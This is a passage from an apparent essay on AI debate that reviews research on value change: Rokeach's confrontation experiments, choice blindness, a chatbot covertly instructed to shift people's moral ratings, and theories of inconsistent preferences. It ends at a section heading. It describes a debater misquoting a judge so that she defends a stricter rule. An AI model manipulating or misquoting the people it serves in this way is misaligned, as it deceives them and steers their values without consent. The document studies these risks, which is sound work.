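The figures in the fifth step were real:

| Position on civil rights | Place of freedom | Place of equality |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic, and had taken part | 6 | 5 |
| Sympathetic, but had not taken part | 1 | 11 |
| Not sympathetic | 2 | 17 |

A control group only ranked the values. Rokeach asked both groups to rank them again after three weeks, three to five months, and 15 to 17 months. The table gives the average changes after three weeks and after 15 to 17 months. For the two values, a positive number is how many places students moved the value up the list. For civil rights, it means they scored higher on a questionnaire about their attitudes.

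| | Treated, 3 weeks | Control, 3 weeks | Treated, 15–17 months | Control, 15–17 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | +1.91 | +0.68 | +2.68 | +0.32 |
| Freedom | +1.48 | +0.20 | +1.59 | +0.22 |
| Support for civil rights | −0.46 | −0.69 | +2.79 | +0.86 |

The students' values changed within three weeks, but their attitudes to civil rights took months to follow. Rokeach's theory predicts this order. However, the control group's attitudes also drifted towards civil rights, so events outside the experiment may explain part of the later change. The treated students were also more likely than the control group to do things like join the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organisation. Rokeach observed their behaviour for up to 21 months.

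An earlier study by Rokeach is less convincing. Treated students moved equality up by about one and a half places in three weeks, but the control group also moved it up, by 0.79. He compared each group with its own starting point and didn't report how much individual changes varied. If they varied as much as in a later experiment at the same university, the difference between the groups in the earlier study could be due to chance. On the same assumption, the difference for equality after 15 to 17 months in the table above is much too large to be due to chance.

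### The repair that the message favoured

Ranking freedom first and equality eleventh conflicts with support for civil rights only if we assume that people who rank freedom far above equality care about their own freedom and not other people's. The experimenter supplied that assumption. Like the spending rule in the hospital case, it sounds reasonable, but a student could have rejected it. She might have ranked freedom first because she wanted it for everybody, or ranked equality low because she thought equality would follow once everyone was free.

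She could also have accepted the premise and resolved the conflict in another way. She could have moved freedom down the list, which would also have narrowed the gap between the two values that the message criticised. She could have become less sympathetic to civil rights. Or she could have kept both her ranking and her attitude, and concluded that she was more selfish than she had thought. The message presented none of these as a solution. Its example to follow was the civil rights activists, who had put equality slightly above freedom.

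After 15 to 17 months, the students had moved equality up their rankings by an average of 2.68 places and freedom by 1.59, so the gap that had supposedly troubled them had narrowed by only about one place. A student trying to remove the conflict would have had no reason to move freedom up.

The way the experimenter presented the peers' ranking may partly explain this. Freedom was "first" because its average place was better than that of any other value, but that average could be well below first. In a later sample from the same university, it was about fifth. A student who had put freedom fourth might have thought the table showed her peers ranking it higher than she did, and moved it up to match. The table was accurate, but it may have had its effect partly because students misread it.

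A ranking also has a fixed number of places, so when two values rise, others must fall. The other 16 values fell by about a quarter of a place each on average, though the message contained no criticism of them. Later researchers confronted people about one set of social values and found that values serving similar motives also became more important to them, values serving opposing motives became less important, and unrelated values stayed the same. A debater who persuades the hospital judge to care more about numbers may similarly lead her to care less about loyalty or personal attention to patients, even if neither came up in the debate.

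### The experimenter's interpretation

Rokeach's students received several kinds of information at once. McLellan separated three of them: the student's own ranking, her peers' ranking, and the experimenter's interpretation of the figures. He randomly assigned about 290 white undergraduates to five groups. One group went through the full procedure, and three others each lacked one kind of information. The fifth, a control group, ranked the values and saw the peers' average order, but nobody drew their attention to freedom or equality. The table shows the average rank of each value four weeks later, adjusted for differences at the start. A lower number means the value was more important to the students.

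| What the students received | Equality | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Own ranking, peers' ranking and interpretation | 7.55 | 4.87 |
| Peers' ranking and interpretation | 8.60 | 4.33 |
| Own ranking and interpretation | 9.14 | 5.95 |
| Own ranking and peers' ranking | 9.17 | 5.52 |
| Control group | 9.42 | 5.75 |

The full procedure worked again. Students who never ranked their own values in the session also came to rank freedom higher, though their change on equality was smaller and could be due to chance. Neither of the other two versions had a detectable effect on either value.

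The group given no interpretation matters most for debate. These students had everything they needed to find the conflict themselves. They saw their own ranking and the figures on civil rights, and the experimenter pointed out the two values and asked them to write down what the figures meant to them. Yet they changed hardly more than the control group. McLellan had predicted this because he thought that people defend themselves against noticing unflattering contradictions, so the experimenter has to state the contradiction openly. On his account, the experimenter provides "a catalytic surface on which the subject discovers his own inconsistency" rather than persuading anyone.

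One can just as easily read the result the other way. Students learned which of their values looked bad only from the interpretation, and those who didn't receive it left their values alone. If students had been troubled by an inconsistency of their own, some should have found it in the figures. McLellan's experiment doesn't show which reading is right, because the same few sentences both pointed out the conflict and indicated how to resolve it. An experimenter could have separated the two readings by telling one group that caring about equality meant ranking it higher, and another that caring about freedom for all meant equality didn't need a high rank of its own.

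McLellan also expected students to need their peers' ranking, because it reassured them that the labels on the list stood for real differences in what people cared about. Many people found ranking the values so hard that they thought they had done it almost at random. He said he didn't know whether the peer information had to be correct. In his theory, it only has to make the student take her own ranking seriously, and a false table might do that just as well.

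A later experiment contradicts him on this point. It compared a control group with students given one of four versions of the message. The first version relied only on the student's own values. The second showed only the ranking of a group she might identify with. The third used that group's ranking to suggest that her values clashed with her view of herself, and the fourth was a near copy of Rokeach's original. Only the first raised students' ranking of equality significantly more than the control condition did, so even the near copy failed. The evidence on whether people need to see their peers' values is therefore mixed, but in both experiments a list of other people's values had little effect unless the student was also told what it implied about her.

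The students in McLellan's experiment did not know what it was for. An information sheet assured them that there was "no intent on our part to deceive or unwittingly manipulate any participant". McLellan told them that he was studying how values and attitudes are related, and that the final questionnaires had been improved using their comments. The booklet they received at the end still didn't mention that he had expected their values to change. Even if the message helped them see what they cared about, they had no chance to consider why he was showing it to them.

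### Labour unions instead of civil rights

If people change because they notice an inconsistency, the same kind of message should work on other topics. An experiment at Michigan State in 1970 tested this by changing parts of Rokeach's message. Both new versions replaced freedom with happiness, so students read that their peers ranked happiness second and equality eleventh, and were apparently more interested in their own happiness than in other people's. One version kept the figures on civil rights, while the other replaced civil rights with labour unions throughout.

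The experimenter could use real figures because he had first surveyed 114 students about sixteen subjects, including the police, computers, the military draft and hippies. He was looking for a subject that was related to two values in the way that civil rights was related to freedom and equality. Labour unions came closest, but the two values were happiness and equality.

| Position | Happiness and equality, civil rights version | Happiness and equality, labour union version |
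|---|---|---|
| In favour (for civil rights, had also taken part) | 4 and 5 | 5 and 7 |
| In between | 2 and 11 | 4 and 11 |
| Against | 1 and 17 | 4 and 13 |

Six weeks later, the students who had read the civil rights version had moved equality up by 2.29 places on average. Those who had read about labour unions had moved it up by 0.62, compared with 0.48 in the control group. The labour union version had no detectable effect on any of the values or attitudes the experiment was meant to change.

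Both versions contained the same accusation of inconsistency, in almost the same words, so the form of the argument can't explain the difference. The experimenter guessed that students changed because the civil rights version made them feel selfish. In 1970, a student had reason to feel ashamed of sharing her priorities with opponents of civil rights, but sharing them with opponents of labour unions was much less embarrassing. However, the figures in the labour union version were also less striking, because opponents of unions had put equality nine places below happiness, while opponents of civil rights had put it 16 places below. With 37 students in one group and 52 in the other, the experiment was too small to show how much this mattered.

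Even in the civil rights version, a fair number of students probably left equality where it was or moved it down, since individual changes in its rank at six weeks had a standard deviation of about four places. Part of this variation was noise. Students who ranked the same list twice, about three weeks apart, often moved values for no apparent reason, and the correlation between a value's first and second rank averaged 0.64. The civil rights version also did not change attitudes to civil rights, though six weeks may have been too short, since that change took months in Rokeach's students.

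### Changes that fit a person's self-image

Rokeach's theory can accommodate the failure of the labour union version because it relies less on logical conflict than most theories of inconsistency at the time, which concerned two beliefs that don't fit together. In Rokeach's theory, the conflict is always between the self and how a person thinks she is performing or behaving, and people change when they become dissatisfied with themselves. A student who thinks of herself as fair-minded will therefore move equality up if she finds it near the bottom of her list, but a student who doesn't think of herself that way has no such reason to.

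McLellan concluded that an experimenter's influence over other people's values is "not an arbitrary power". The experimenter has to guess correctly how people already see themselves, and can only expect their values to move closer to that self-image. On this view, value confrontation would be a kind of clarification even when the experimenter prefers a particular outcome, because it works only when that outcome is already part of how the person sees herself.

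One failed attempt seems to support him. *The Functional Relationship Between Values, Attitudes, and Black Militancy* (Weddell, 1971) studied values and militancy among black students. According to McLellan, students at a southern university were given a message saying that black people who ranked "a world at peace" first and "black value system" fifteenth cared more about peace than about the oppression of their own people. Students who filled in the questionnaires straight afterwards ranked the two values differently from a control group, but there was no difference after three or six weeks, and attitudes didn't change at any point. Weddell saw this as a weakness in Rokeach's theory. McLellan replied that the students probably didn't think of themselves as opposed to peace, and that accepting the message meant giving up something they valued highly. Rokeach had asked his students to think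 more of equality without asking them to think less of freedom.

This reply may be right, but it came after the result. If the only evidence that a message matched people's self-image is whether it worked, no experiment could count against the theory. McLellan admitted that nobody doing this research, himself included, had yet measured how the students saw themselves. They had assumed that college students thought of themselves as democratic and fair.

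Grube (1976), in *The Unidirectional Nature of Value Change*, came closer to a proper test by making the prediction in advance. All his students had ranked equality between thirteenth and last. He divided them into one group whose low ranking should clash with how they saw themselves and another whose low ranking should fit, then gave both a message designed to make them rank equality higher. Five weeks later, equality had risen significantly in the first group's rankings but not in the second's. This is the best evidence that exposing a conflict doesn't simply push everyone in the direction the experimenter wants.

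Rokeach and Grube later wrote a chapter called "Can Values Be Manipulated Arbitrarily?" According to the theory they shared, the answer is no, and Grube's result supports it. But he only tried to make students value equality more. To show that values can be changed in only one direction, an experimenter would also have to try and fail to make students who see themselves as egalitarian value equality less. The students who didn't change had also received a message written for other people. A message that appealed to something they prided themselves on, such as patriotism or religious duty, might have changed their values.

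The second point is more important for debate, because most people see themselves in more than one way. The hospital judge may think of herself as fair, compassionate and loyal to people in her care. The debater for screening could tell her that people who fund the named patient care about those they can see and are indifferent to everybody else. The debater for the patient could tell her that people who fund the screening would let a woman die to improve a statistic. Each message shows her a conflict between one of her commitments and part of her self-image, and if Rokeach is right, either could produce a lasting change. Her self-image limits how the debaters can influence her, but it allows either outcome.

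Some people also change their values without facing a contradiction. McLellan describes an experiment in which students read part of a speech by a well-known social psychologist, who argued that "a world of beauty" deserved a higher place than most people gave it. The students ranked it higher immediately afterwards, and those who returned a month later still did. The experimenter considered this ordinary persuasion, but McLellan thought it was value confrontation. On McLellan's account, the students probably saw themselves as caring about the environment and realized from the speech that they had ranked beauty too low to fit that self-image. But if a speech in praise of beauty counts as exposing an inconsistency, then it seems almost any successful argument about values would too.

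It is also hard to predict who will change. McLellan reviews studies that found no differences in dogmatism, neuroticism, social inhibition or feelings of inadequacy between students whose values had changed and students whose values hadn't. His own experiment also sorted students into three levels of moral reasoning, based on how they justified their answers to moral dilemmas. Students at the highest level had the most stable values overall, but a student's level did little to predict how they would respond to the message. So choosing judges with the right personality wouldn't easily protect a debate. Privacy made no difference either in another experiment he cites, where students changed as much in a face-to-face session with the experimenter as in an anonymous group.

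### Defending an answer one never gave

All these students saw their own real answers, but Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg of Lund University in Sweden have shown people false ones. They use the term "choice blindness" for failing to notice that an outcome or answer isn't the one you chose. In their first experiments, people picked the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected.

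In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Strandberg published a version about morality, in which 160 people filled in a survey on a clipboard, rating how far they agreed with statements about moral principles or issues in the news. When people turned the page, part of the sheet stuck to the back of the clipboard and revealed different wording underneath. This reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged, so someone who had agreed that a practice should be permitted now appeared to have agreed that it should be forbidden. The experimenter then asked people to read out some of their answers and explain them. Most of the reversals went unnoticed, and 69% of people missed at least one of the two. Many gave clear arguments for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

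A later pair of experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, published in 2018, suggests that some people who accept altered answers really do change their minds, rather than just going along with a mistake to get through a survey. In the first, 140 people answered questions about political issues, and the experimenters secretly altered some answers so that they fell on the other side of the issue. People corrected only about half of the alterations. Those who accepted an altered answer tended to move towards it when they rated the same issue again, both later in the session and a week afterwards. The shift was considerably larger among people the experimenters had asked to give reasons for the answer. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results. People who were better at analytical reasoning corrected more of the alterations, but people who were more involved in politics did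 not.

A debater could take advantage of this. Suppose the judge said early on that money should usually go where it saves the most lives. An hour later the debater for screening says, "You told us that money should go where it saves the most. Why do you think that matters?" The judge may not notice that "usually" is missing. If she answers, she gives reasons for a stricter rule than the one she accepted, and may come to believe it. The debater can then show her that the rule conflicts with her verdict for the patient. By then the conflict will be real, but only because the debater helped create it. Misquoting her slightly and asking for an explanation is also easier than equivocating, which requires finding a word with two meanings.

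Keeping a list of the judge's commitments, as in Hamblin's formal dialogues, would help only if the debaters couldn't alter or summarise it. In the clipboard experiment, the written record had changed, and people trusted it over their own memories. An honest opponent could also correct the quotation if it wanted to, but an opponent that benefits from the same mistake has no reason to do so.

These experiments also show that durability alone can't establish that a new commitment was there before the experiment. The political attitudes lasted a week, although they began with a false claim about what the person had said. Once people have argued for a position, they may remember it as theirs however they came to it. This undermines one argument for reading Rokeach's results as clarification, which is that students must really have held a value they still ranked higher after 15 months, since the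 effect of mere pressure would have worn off, as it seems to have done with Weddell's students. Rokeach's evidence remains stronger, though, because a week is much shorter than 15 months.

### Chatbots and moral ratings

Rokeach's experimenters gave every student in a group much the same message, whereas a chatbot can respond to what each person says. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong discussed moral violations with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change how they rated those violations.

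Participants considered eight scenarios. In one, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance, and in another, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and how much punishment the person deserved. After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies, and then rated the act again. For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the act. It argued for a more lenient view if the participant's first rating was above 5, a stricter view if the rating was below 5, and one of the two at random if the rating was exactly 5. For the other four, a second chatbot talked about a neutral subject, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Between 14 and 16 days later, 47 participants rated all eight acts again.

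The table gives the average ratings of the 26 people who came back and who had experienced arguments in both directions.

| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Talked about something neutral | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

All 47 people had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued for leniency, and their average rating in those conversations fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. Ratings of deserved punishment changed much less consistently. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues infer that participants weren't aware of the attempt to influence them. That is possible, but people can notice that a chatbot is arguing with them and still like it.

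The data support the conclusion that most of the change was still there two weeks later. Teng and colleagues also suggest that the effect grew stronger over that time. The average ratings did move slightly further in the direction the chatbot had argued for, but the differences between the second and third ratings were well within chance.

That change is difficult to interpret because the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale. People who give an unusually low rating once tend to give a higher one next time, and people who give an unusually high one tend to give a lower one, even if nobody talks to them, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The neutral conversations aren't an obvious check on this, since they covered scenarios with both high and low ratings, and opposite movements would cancel out in the average. A better check would be whether ratings that started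 below 5 in the neutral condition also rose. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that, in their view, rule out regression to the mean, but choosing the direction at random for every scenario would have been the simplest way to remove the doubt. The chatbot never argued for a strict person to be stricter or a lenient person to be more lenient, so the experiment doesn't show that it could move any given person in either direction.

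The neutral conversations differed from the others in topic as well as persuasion. They were about pets, while people in the other conversations spent five minutes thinking about the manager. Some of those people might have moderated their first reaction after discussing the case with anybody, including a chatbot that took no side.

The study's title refers to moral values, but participants rated particular acts, not general principles. The researchers chose acts whose average ratings in a pilot study fell near the middle of the scale, which left room for movement both ways. The boxcar experiments found that verdicts on cases are easier to shift than principles. And since the chatbot pushed the same person in opposite directions on different scenarios, it can't have been bringing her ratings into line with one underlying principle. Among the 26 people in the table, the average gap between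 the acts they had judged harshly and those they had judged mildly shrank from 4.3 points to 2.3. A person who thought that hitting a pupil was far worse than passing the ball only to friends ended up seeing less difference between them. She may have had good reasons for her original distinction, and the researchers didn't ask whether she still endorsed it.

The chatbot was also instructed to raise or lower a rating, not to find contradictions, and it could use any argument that seemed likely to work. It may sometimes have reminded a participant of another case she judged differently, but it may equally have offered excuses for the manager or described the harm to his staff. Teng and colleagues recorded every conversation, so someone could check whether ratings moved more when the chatbot appealed to something the participant had already said. Until someone does, the experiment is evidence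 that a short conversation with a chatbot can probably change how people judge particular acts, but we don't know how much of that change came from exposing an inconsistency.

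## Whether the judge has settled values to reveal

A lasting change in people's stated values doesn't by itself show whether they moved towards something they already wanted. That depends on whether anything about the judge favoured one way of resolving the inconsistency before the debater spoke. Suppose she withdraws her verdict for the named patient and awards the debate to screening. She may have corrected a mistake, chosen one of several answers open to her, or formed a preference where she had none. She may also have been wrong to withdraw the verdict at all. Each of these views has serious defenders.

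### Errors around a settled view

The most reassuring view is that the judge has settled values and her inconsistent answers are errors that careful reflection would remove. Rawls's method fits this view well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it responds to the worry that our moral judgements contain "irregularities and distortions". Knight's *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* describes considered judgements as free of errors. If the judge favoured the patient only because she was tired or had just seen the patient's photograph, her verdict wouldn't count as a considered judgement. Daniels's wide equilibrium gives her more ways to catch such errors.

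Many economists treat inconsistent choices in a similar way, by trying to reconstruct what a person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe and criticise this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Its best-known supporters, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, count a decision as bad if the person wouldn't have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Irving and Askell's definition of alignment sets aside much the same limitations.

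In 2001, Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker applied the idea to medicine. In their example, a physician must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who earlier gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. Bleichrodt and his coauthors attribute the inconsistencies to the survey, which they say measured the patient's values badly. Ideally, an interviewer would have asked the patient to reconsider the conflicting answers. Since it is too late for that, the physician can fit a model of how people actually respond to risk, which allows for distorted probabilities and an exaggerated fear of losses. She then corrects for these distortions to work out what the patient would have chosen.

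This approach is right in some cases. Energy companies sell the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest, but nobody concludes that they wanted to pay more. People also sometimes behave as if they were correcting mistakes. The students who reconsidered their retirement investments changed many of their inconsistent answers and almost none of their consistent ones.

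With tariffs, however, we can tell from the price list which choice is the mistake. Infante and colleagues contrast this with an experiment on coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but we can't tell from that whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

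Savage's correction has the same weakness. He decided which of his two choices to change by asking himself a third question, whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He wouldn't, so he kept the first choice and reversed the second. As Infante and colleagues point out, the third answer only added another preference to the conflict, until Savage decided to trust it more than the others. He was entitled to do that, but a different series of questions might have led him to a different conclusion. A debater who asks the hospital judge about emergency wards or vaccines is also asking her a third question, chosen for the answer she is likely to give.

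The best evidence that the judge has settled values would be that she makes the same repair each time the conflict is raised independently. Different debaters could raise it on different days and in different orders. If she chose at random among her three repairs each time, she would make the same repair in two trials a third of the time, and in four trials only once in 27. The experimenter should record which commitment she gives up as well as where the money goes, because two of the three repairs fund the patient, so two random choices would agree about the money five times out of nine.

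Agreement of this kind is weak evidence if the routes share a source of error. If the patient's photograph is on the table every time, the photograph alone may explain a consistent preference for the patient. The judge may also remember her first repair and repeat it. Repairs that change with the order of the questions would be evidence against settled values.

### Several acceptable end points

If the judge's repairs do depend on the route, she may still be right to want consistency, but more than one consistent view may be open to her, as in many of the computer simulations. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, argues that economists overlook this possibility. Even if a person ought to have a precise preference, there may be no particular one that she ought to have.

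One of Thoma's examples is a choice between three flats at the same price.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

Someone choosing between three flats, C, D and E, wants a large flat with a short commute, close to nature. She prefers D to C because it is larger and has a shorter commute, E to D because it is larger and closer to nature, and C to E because it has a shorter commute and is closer to nature. Two of her three desires support each preference, so her preferences form a circle, as majority votes can. Thoma grants, for the sake of argument, that rationality requires her to break the circle. The standard theory of rational choice doesn't determine where she should break it, and her desires may not either. Until she settles the matter, there may be no fact about which flat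 is best for her.

Vague desires can have the same effect. If she wants a tasteful flat, replacing one gilded door handle can't make a tasteless flat tasteful, but replacing enough fittings will. The hospital judge's concern for people she can identify is vague in the same way. She counts a patient with a name and a photograph as identifiable, but not someone known only as a member of a large statistical group, and she may have no view about a patient known only by a case number, an age and a diagnosis.

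Thoma's account still leaves room for mistakes. Ideally, a person's preferences reflect all her underlying desires and commitments, and a preference that they clearly don't support is an error by her own standards. In the hospital case, the judge's desires and commitments may rule out denying that lives count equally, but leave her free to give up either the spending rule or her verdict for the patient. If so, a debater who talks her out of denying equality has clarified what she thinks. If the debater then persuades her to favor screening, it has helped her decide something she hadn't settled. This seems the most plausible description of the case, so one debate can both clarify a judge's values and steer them.

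More reflection may not settle the remaining questions, because somebody has to decide what the reflection includes. The judge could spend an hour at the patient's bedside, or an hour with people who are alive because an earlier screening programme found their disease. Both would teach her something true, but they might lead her to resolve the inconsistency in different ways. If her real values are defined as those she would have after ideal reflection, she can't use them to decide which hour ideal reflection includes. She can ask herself which kind of reflection she trusts more, but her answers may conflict too.

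Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath's 2010 article "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" raises a difficulty for the view that all coherent end points are equally good. They imagine someone whose considered judgements include the belief that people are sometimes required to kill at random. This person could follow Rawls's method faultlessly and reach a coherent but unreasonable view. If coherence isn't enough, some further standard has to separate good end points from bad ones, and it might also favour one side in the hospital case. But the standard that rules out random killing is much less controversial than any standard that would choose between the patient and the screening. The two debaters would argue about that second kind of standard too, and the judge would have to assess their arguments with the commitments she already has.

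An experimenter would repeat each route as well as vary it, to tell a judge with several end points from a careless one. A careless judge's answers differ even when the questions come in the same order, while the answers of a judge with several end points change with the route but stay the same when it is repeated. The experimenter could then show the judge written statements of both views. If she says she could accept either, that supports the idea that both were open to her. If she keeps rejecting one, even right after adopting it in a debate, something in her outlook opposes it.

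### No consistent chooser underneath

Infante and colleagues set out in full the objection that Irving and Askell quoted from Sugden. They argue that preference purification relies on an "inner rational agent", and that nobody has explained in psychological terms how this agent reasons or where its preferences come from. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's point that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do.

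Their main argument starts from an ordinary man called Joe, who goes to a cafeteria that sells cake and fruit and takes whichever is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is an imagined man exactly like Joe, except that he has perfect attention, memory, intelligence and self-control, and knows everything that anyone has ever published. By Sunstein and Thaler's criterion, SuperReasoner's choice shows what Joe really prefers. Would the display affect SuperReasoner?

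He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these facts don't determine how he should weigh health against enjoyment, and neither does any known calculation. Suppose his reasoning ranks neither option above the other. He still feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front of the counter. If he follows it, he makes no mistake in reasoning, so removing all of Joe's errors may leave Joe just as dependent on the display.

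A defender of purification could argue that a fully rational person must rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner would then have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit, arbitrarily if necessary. Infante and colleagues answer that we may have no way to know which ranking he would invent, and that this ranking would be latent in Joe "only in the most tenuous sense".

The hospital judge could also have a flawless counterpart who knows every medical fact, never tires and understands that a photograph can move her. She still cares about both the patient in the photograph and the five. If no principle of reasoning determines how much being able to identify someone should matter, she may fund whichever plan the last speaker made more vivid. A debater that claims to speak for what the judge would want without her biases would then be appealing to someone who doesn't have an answer either.

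One reply is that purification doesn't require a perfect reasoner hidden inside the person. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends this reply by distinguishing procedural rationality from structural rationality, which is usually understood as whether a person's attitudes fit together. Purified preferences can then be an external standard for judging her attitudes. Thoma also thinks that economists can do without the inner agent. If the person choosing a flat already had a consistent ranking, her circular choices would have to involve some weakness of will, and there is no reason to think that they always do. But this defence only supports the idea that the judge's commitments should fit together. Since they can fit together in more than one way, it justifies calling her inconsistent but doesn't establish what she wanted.

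For cases where somebody has to act anyway, Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest aim called regularisation. A model of unemployment may need a single home address for every job seeker, although some people have two homes and others have none. The researcher assigns addresses by a partly arbitrary rule and doesn't claim to have discovered where these people really live. Similarly, the hospital may need one written policy for its fund. A debater could offer the judge a workable policy that fits most of what she said, and admit that it had to choose on some points. It would be claiming more than it knows if it said she had believed in that policy all along.

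An experimenter could test whether the judge has consistent underlying preferences by removing the errors that everyone recognises, making sure that she is rested, understands the numbers and has worked through the logic of her three commitments. If her choice then no longer depended on which plan came first or which one had a photograph, the earlier variation was probably error. If it still depended on them, and she saw nothing wrong with her reasoning, that would support Infante and colleagues.

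### Telling preferences from mistakes

Even if the judge has settled values, nobody can identify them from her behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a result of this kind about systems that try to learn what people want from what they do (*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, 2017).

They describe a person using two components. A reward function, *R*, scores each action in each situation and represents what she wants. A planner, *p*, turns a reward function into a policy, *π*, which determines how she acts. The planner contains all her skill, bias and confusion. An observer can see only the policy, and any pair of planner and reward function for which *p*(*R*) = *π* explains it equally well.

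Suppose the judge always funds the screening. Let *R* give screening a score of 1 and the patient a score of 0, so that −*R* gives them −1 and 0. Here are two explanations of her choice:

- She wants the screening and does what she wants most: the maximum of *R* is screening.
- She wants the patient treated and does what she wants least: the minimum of −*R* is screening.

The explanations attribute opposite wishes to the judge but predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner, because there is always a planner that produces the policy *π* no matter what the person wants. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, since the result holds even if the observer knows her policy perfectly. Whatever an assistant does on her behalf, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function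 that fits her behaviour.

Scientists usually deal with such rivals by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Reversing the sign of both adds very little to the program, so the explanation with the opposite wishes is about as simple as the true one. Some absurd explanations are simpler still, such as that the judge wants nothing and merely follows her policy, which leaves no biases to describe. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first because program length depends on the programming language. In some contrived languages the sensible explanation would be the shortest, so Armstrong and Mindermann claim the result only for reasonable languages.

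Asking the judge doesn't solve the problem, because her answers are also behaviour that we have to interpret. Savage wrote that he had corrected an error, but he could have written the same thing whether he had found his real preference or wanted to keep his theory. To take his word for it, we have to assume something about when people are right about themselves.

The result matters even though nobody believes that the judge does the opposite of what she wants, because the hospital case has two more credible explanations. The first is that she wants to save as many people as possible, and pity for the patient distorts her judgement. The second is that she wants to stand by a person in the hospital's care, and the arithmetic distracts her. Both explain why she favours the patient when she sees the photograph and screening when she sees the numbers. Each debater will offer her one of them.

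Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system has to start with what they call normative assumptions, which it can't learn by observation alone. They don't conclude that people have no preferences. People seem to share many normative assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. One is that calm judgements are better evidence than tired ones, and another is that independent routes are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. Without the second, even four routes ending in the same repair wouldn't show that the judge had settled values. Few people would dispute either assumption, but neither determines whether pity or arithmetic is the distraction.

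### Leaving the conflict in place

A judge whose values conflict may not need to revise them. In his 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency", the British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that conflicts between obligations are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. Someone who discovers that two of her beliefs can't both be true has a reason to doubt at least one of them. If she can't satisfy two desires together, she may have to give up satisfying one, but she can still have that desire and regret the loss. Similarly, acting on one of two conflicting obligations doesn't show that the other was never real.

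Applied to the hospital, his argument concerns three claims:

1. The hospital ought to treat the patient.
2. The hospital ought to fund the screening.
3. It can't do both.

To derive a contradiction, a debater needs two further principles. The first, which philosophers call agglomeration, is that if the hospital ought to do each of two things, it ought to do both together. The second is that nobody ought to do what is impossible. Williams rejected agglomeration, and without it all three claims can be true. The judge can fund the screening and still believe that the hospital has failed the patient, which would give her reason to explain the decision to the patient and look for money elsewhere.

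If the debater persuades her that her verdict for the patient was simply a mistake, she loses those reasons. Exposing the conflict would then have taken away something she cared about, even if screening was the better use of the money.

The strongest reply is that her original verdict was about what the fund should do with a single sum of money, all things considered, so she can't fund the screening and keep that verdict. Williams's approach preserves an obligation to the patient by changing the verdict into a weaker claim, which is one of the qualified repairs she could have made. It also leaves open which obligation she should act on, and the debaters can still steer that choice. Regret is weak evidence, because people can feel guilty about breaking rules that they rightly stopped believing in years ago.

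The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose a more limited way of tolerating conflict, which doesn't depend on Williams's view of obligation. Their proposal, as Infante and colleagues report it, treats one option as better for a person only if she prefers it regardless of circumstances that shouldn't matter, such as how the options are displayed. For other pairs, a planner has "to live with whatever ambiguity remains". Infante and colleagues find this rather unhelpful as it stands, since it may leave many questions unanswered. Thoma counts it among the approaches that avoid the precision fallacy.

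An AI system that serves the judge could benefit from leaving some questions unanswered. Suppose she always prefers screening when it would save a thousand people, but when it would save five, her answer depends on which debater speaks first. The system could act on her preference in the first case. In the second, it could tell her that her answer varies and leave the decision to her. A debate that must end with a winner pushes her to decide the second case as if her preference were as settled as in the first, unless a debater can also win by showing that her values don't yet decide the question.

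If the judge leaves a conflict unresolved, she may only be tired, as some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants may have been. Her later choices would be a better test. Suppose she funds the screening, and a month later a donor gives the hospital enough money to treat the patient or to buy equipment that would save two other people. If she spends it on the patient and says that the hospital still owed the patient something, she kept her earlier commitment through the debate. If she buys the equipment without hesitating, she probably gave that commitment up.

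## Whether an opposing debater prevents steering

If the judge has no settled way to resolve her conflict, a single skilful adviser could choose one for her. AI debate gives her two advisers with opposite interests, so the debater for the patient gains by undoing any attempt by the debater for screening to steer her. Irving and colleagues rely on the same competition to catch lies about facts.

When one debater recommends a repair to the judge's values, its opponent can propose another that is just as consistent, or show that the recommended one conflicts with something else the judge believes. It can also draw a distinction that the first debater left out, or warn the judge that the first debater is pressuring her. The opponent has reason to do these things even if it doesn't care about the judge, because they can help it win.

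### Four turns about the hospital fund

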